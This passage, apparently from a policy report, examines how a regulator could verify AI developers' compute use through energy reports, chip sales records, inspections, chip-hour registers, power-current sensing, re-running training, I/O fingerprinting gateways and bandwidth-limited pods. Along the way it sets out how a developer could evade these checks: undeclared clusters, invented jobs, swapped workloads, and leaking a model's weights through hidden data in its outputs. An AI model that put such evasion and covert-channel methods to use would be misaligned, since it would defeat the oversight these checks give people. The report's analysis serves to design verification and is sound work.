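The EIA may collect some of this information without a new law. In April 2026 it told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey of data centres' energy use, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). At the time, it was running three pilot studies, including one of operators in Texas.

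The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive set a reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, a hundredth of the level in the Beyer-Barragán bill and enough for only about 600 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio. Operators have to report each year the site's owner, operator and location, its installed power and energy consumption, and how much data flows in and out. The directive does not single out AI, so a regulator would have to search a very long list of data centres for the few that could train a large model.

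The data traffic figure could help with that search. Training usually produces little outside traffic, so a site that uses a lot of energy but has little outside traffic might be doing large-scale training. This would be weak evidence, because an annual total would mix a month of training with eleven months of other work.

The same problem limits all annual energy reports. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity. A company that reported 70 per cent would look normal whether it had trained one enormous model that year or only served users. These reports are much better at showing that a site exists and roughly how big it is. If BIS had a list of every site above 50 megawatts, it could ask each operator that had not filed a cluster report why.

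### Following the chips

A regulator using sales records would find out how many chips a company had received and ask where they were, rather than start by looking for buildings.

Epoch AI has built a public, industry-wide database of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Decoder reported on it in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Because companies often don't disclose exact sales, Epoch AI relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. According to a related Epoch AI dataset, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

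Because of this concentration, a regulator could account for most of the capacity by questioning a handful of companies. It could also get better data than Epoch AI has by requiring chip makers to report large sales, as Chaudhry proposed for the Future of Life Institute.

Suppose Nvidia's records showed that a company had received chips worth 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the company had reported clusters totalling 380,000. The missing 120,000 would be enough for a reportable cluster, but they could also be in a warehouse, in several clusters too small to require reporting, or in a foreign subsidiary's data centre, and the company may have sold some of them. It would have to explain the gap in a way the regulator could check. Nvidia has little reason to falsify its invoices to help a customer.

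Sales records are a better check on a company's total than satellite images because they count chips directly and identify the type. They don't show where the chips went after delivery or how they are connected. A smaller problem is the delay between sale and use, which Epoch AI generally assumes is about three months and Cottier and Bye assumed was four for Huawei. A regulator would need to allow for chips that have been sold but aren't yet in use.

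Sales records show who bought the chips, but the buyer may lease them to another company. For example, AI XPV Platform will appear as the buyer of the TPU systems that Anthropic plans to use. A regulator who compared Anthropic's purchases with its declared clusters would find that it had declared far more machines than it had bought. Resales would also make it harder to tell who has the chips, and a company that wanted to hide a cluster could buy small lots through resellers. The regulator would have to require reports of leases and resales as well as sales.

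The check is also weaker for companies that design their own chips. When Google installs TPUs in its own data centre, there is no sale to an outside customer. This gap matters more because Google is one of the developers whose training leaves no record with a cloud provider. But Google does not manufacture the chips itself, so a regulator could ask its suppliers how many they had delivered. That total would include TPUs Google later passed on to customers such as Anthropic, and only Google could say how many had stayed in its own clusters.

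## How declared hardware and its use could be verified

When a developer runs its own machines, a regulator has only the developer's word that its capacity report and logs are accurate. Researchers have proposed ways to check them against things the developer can't easily alter, such as the chips, the electricity they draw and the data that leaves the building. They designed most of these methods for treaties between rival states, and have tried very few on a large cluster.

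Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. Adapted to a domestic regulator, these are to check that:

- each declared job ran as the developer described it;
- the declared models, data and code follow the rules;
- the declared clusters did no large undeclared jobs;
- the developer has no large undeclared clusters.

A developer that wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to get around, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

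### Counting the chips and tracing their connections

The simplest way to check a declared cluster is to send inspectors. They could count the chips, record their serial numbers, trace the network cables and install cameras to show whether anyone later adds or removes machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could start counting chips within a year. They would need to enter the building but not to see any code.

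Chips could also let a regulator verify their configuration remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that each hold a secret cryptographic key. Before two chips exchange data, they use these keys to confirm each other's identity, which could give a regulator a reliable list of the connected chips. A chip could also sign readings from a built-in meter, so that the regulator would know which chip they came from and that nobody had changed them.

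Mapping a whole cluster this way is hard because a server or network switch can identify only the devices directly connected to it. The developer's management software has the full map, but the developer controls that software. The map also changes as engineers replace broken parts. By tampering with just a few devices, the developer could pass training results between two supposedly separate clusters.

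O'Gara and colleagues present these ideas as open research questions, and today's chips may not be secure enough for them. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break the protections of an Intel security module in 2020. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A regulator that can enter the data center would do better to start with inspections.

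### Accounting for the chip-hours

Once the regulator knows how many chips the developer has, it can ask what they were used for. The developer would keep a register of jobs, like the database that Dean and Larsen propose, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The regulator would then compare the chip-hours in the register with the total available.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a version for cloud providers that would add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours the provider billed. Developers aren't billed for using their own machines, but their jobs can be checked against a verified capacity report instead. A cluster at the 16-bit threshold of 101,000 H100s has about 218 million chip-hours available in a 90-day quarter.

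Suppose the developer accounts for 90 per cent of them. The largest training run that could fit in the remainder is:

hidden run = unaccounted share × theoretical speed × utilisation × time

At 40 per cent utilisation, a developer could use the unexplained 10 per cent of hours in a quarter for a training run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the 10^26 at which the 2023 order required a report. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, the run would reach only 7.8 × 10^25. However, a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it later. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training would reach 10^26 operations after about 290 days, so the regulator would have to add up the unexplained hours across quarters.

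Larger companies would have to account for much more of their capacity:

| Declared capacity | Largest run in an unaccounted 10%, over 90 days | Share to account for to rule out a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 101,000 H100-equivalents (the threshold) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 68% |
| 1,019,000 (Abilene) | 3.1 × 10^26 | 97% |
| 5 million (all of Google) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 99.4% |

These figures depend on the regulator knowing how many chip-hours each declared job took. If the regulator has to estimate the chip-hours from the size of the job, it must also assume a utilisation. Suppose the developer of the threshold cluster declares a run of 2.8 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would account for 90 per cent of the chip-hours. But if the engineers reached 50 per cent, it took only 72 per cent of them, and the developer could have used the rest for a hidden run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

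Baker and colleagues recommend that the regulator assume a high utilisation to prevent this. But an honest developer with less efficient software would then seem to have hours unaccounted for. They suggest giving such developers technical help, which is a lot to ask of a regulator.

### Checking the register against electricity use

A chip's electricity use could show whether it was doing the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on a single Nvidia H200, using a sensor clamped to the chip's power supply to record the current while the chip answered prompts or was idle. Software trained on those recordings raised an alarm when the current looked different.

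Kimpson then hid short bursts of training among the declared work. The software detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson also describes two earlier studies in which software learned from labelled examples of training instead. Their software was 97 to 98 per cent accurate, but in one study the detection rate fell to 43 per cent when training was disguised in a way that the examples had not included.

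The new method depends on a reference recording free of undeclared training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference data, the software missed every sample from one run that mixed training with declared work, and it gave no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that the developer wasn't secretly training during the recording.

The results are also hard to extend to a frontier developer. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, and the only declared activities were answering prompts and idling. A developer that openly trains one model and secretly trains another would be much harder to catch, because both jobs are training. If every chip raised false alarms at the same rate, a cluster of 101,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The regulator might have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising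 alarms at once, which a large hidden training run should cause.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A developer with missing chip-hours could invent jobs to fill the gap. Re-running some of the declared work is a way to catch this.

During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model, along with the data, the code and the settings. The regulator would pick pairs of consecutive copies at random and repeat the training on trusted machines, starting from the earlier copy in each pair. If the result matched the later copy, the record of that segment would probably be genuine. If a tenth of the segments were false, 29 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment.

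A developer could still submit code that only appears to train a model, for example by copying in weights prepared earlier. It could also declare nearly the same job twice. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the code, looking for duplicates and making the developer use its training data in a random order it can't choose. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning that produces its data during training.

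Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because different hardware, or the same hardware doing its calculations in a different order, can give slightly different numbers (*Hawkeye*, 2026). The regulator therefore has to reproduce the original conditions very closely or accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) accepts small differences and uses experiments to set how large they can be. It notes that cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees but still require too much computation for routine use in training large models.

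In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a working system, though they designed it to help researchers trust each other's papers. After each training step, it adds a short fingerprint of the model and data to a signed log, and it re-runs some steps at random. Each entry depends on the one before, so the developer can't change an old one without being detected. They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run at about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a 90-day run would take up to 107 days, and nobody knows whether the overhead would be similar for frontier models. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge the program that signs the log.

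Re-running 1 per cent of a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy only 1,000 H100s for about a month at 40 per cent utilisation. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the trusted machines need the developer's weights, code and data. Baker and colleagues propose a shared facility where the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves. The machines could output only whether the results matched, so nobody would have to read the code.

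### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records all the data passing between a cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. All traffic in and out passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's address information that the developer could use to hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one.
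3. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The regulator receives only the hashes.
4. The developer stores the full data.
5. The regulator later picks some hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because optical splitters copy the signals so that each side can check the other's equipment, and both sides contribute to the random numbers. The regulator can't turn a hash back into the original data, but it could guess a very short message by trying every possibility, so each hash should cover a longer stretch of text.

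A developer with a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The regulator would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes. Both volumes assume very wasteful storage. The regulator would not have to check every hash. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

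The developer could still hide information in the answers its models give. Because a re-run may not reproduce an answer exactly, each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the models' calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

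Cankaya and colleagues have a design and a slow software simulation, but no working device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume someone is guarding the building against hidden cables and transmitters.

The gateway would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the cluster, but it would not detect the training. A developer that owns the cluster may not need to take the model out, because it could use the model there for its own research and send out only short results. The regulator would need the register of chip-hours to notice this.

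### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A regulator could also make large training runs impractical on chips that the developer says it uses only to serve customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing the chips into pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

This works because training needs far more communication than serving users does. The paper's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. When several pods train it together, each has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of corrections to the model at every step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs a link of about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that only serves users sends and receives text, which needs just 85 kilobytes a second, or about 1.5 million times less.

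Newer training methods exchange less data, less often. The paper allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, which lowers the required speed to 13.1 megabytes a second. It then suggests a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would still slow training about a hundredfold. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo needed 840 times that limit in the simulation of eight data centres, though with a different model and different groups of chips.

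The method poses little risk to the developer's secrets, because inspectors and cameras can check the network equipment without anyone seeing the code. It could be ready in less than two years, by one estimate, though nobody has tested it on a working cluster. It would affect performance more. At a limit of 1 megabit a second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the developer would need short periods of fast access, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit could also rule out models that produce images or video.

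Pods would have to get smaller as chips improve. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s can perform only 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, far too few for a reportable model. The same number of Rubin chips could perform 2.8 × 10^25 at 8-bit precision. Slow links also wouldn't prevent reinforcement learning, because separate pods can generate training data for a model that the developer updates elsewhere.

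A developer can't train a frontier model under these limits, so the limits would suit only part of its capacity. They would still make the accounting easier. If half of Abilene's chips were in restricted pods, the developer would only have to explain how it used the chip-hours of the other half.

### Why the list of clusters has to be complete

A developer that has two clusters and declares only one can train whatever it likes on the other, even if inspectors count the declared cluster's chips, the register accounts for every chip-hour, the re-runs match and the gateway detects nothing unusual. Cankaya and colleagues state explicitly that their design does not cover undeclared clusters.

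An incomplete list also weakens the checks on the declared cluster. A developer could run some of its declared jobs on the hidden machines and use the time this frees on the declared cluster for secret training. The register would still be consistent, and the re-runs would match because the jobs were real. The register alone would not reveal the switch, though sensors on the declared chips might detect it.

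A capacity report lists a developer's large clusters, but the developer writes it and could leave some out. The regulator would have to look for missing sites using satellite images, permits, energy records and chip sales. The report would also have to cover much smaller clusters than the 2023 order did. Baker and colleagues count a cluster as large if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, whereas the order's threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision.

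Future chips might reduce the need for a list. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, so an undeclared cluster would eventually become useless. The scheme would require tamper-resistant hardware and would give the regulator a powerful means of control. It wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use.

### Are these checks too intrusive for domestic regulation?

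Critics could reasonably object that methods designed for rival governments are excessive for a company that only has to report its training. The gateway would require a developer to keep every user's prompts and the model's answers, perhaps for a year. Re-running would put the developer's most valuable secrets in a shared facility. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

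A domestic regulator can use simpler methods than a foreign inspector because it has legal powers the inspector lacks. It can prosecute people who lie. It can also enter buildings and demand records, as the Bureau of Industry and Security already could under the Defense Production Act. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that, under treaties, physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

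An auditor could count the chips, read the register at the company's offices and ask engineers to explain a few large jobs, without taking away any code or user data. The audit could also ignore small jobs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes limiting audits to customers above a set number of chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so a limit of 10 million would catch it, provided that linked jobs counted as one, and would still exempt most research.

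Interviews and whistleblower protections would also help, because large training projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 222 to Meta's Llama 3. A company hiding a run of that size would need many people to keep quiet, although fewer may need to know as AI does more of the research.

An audit gives weaker evidence than a successful re-run, and a developer that falsified its records carefully might fool an auditor. But audits need no new technology and reveal much less about users and models. The regulator could reserve re-runs and sensors for developers that can't explain a large share of their chip-hours.
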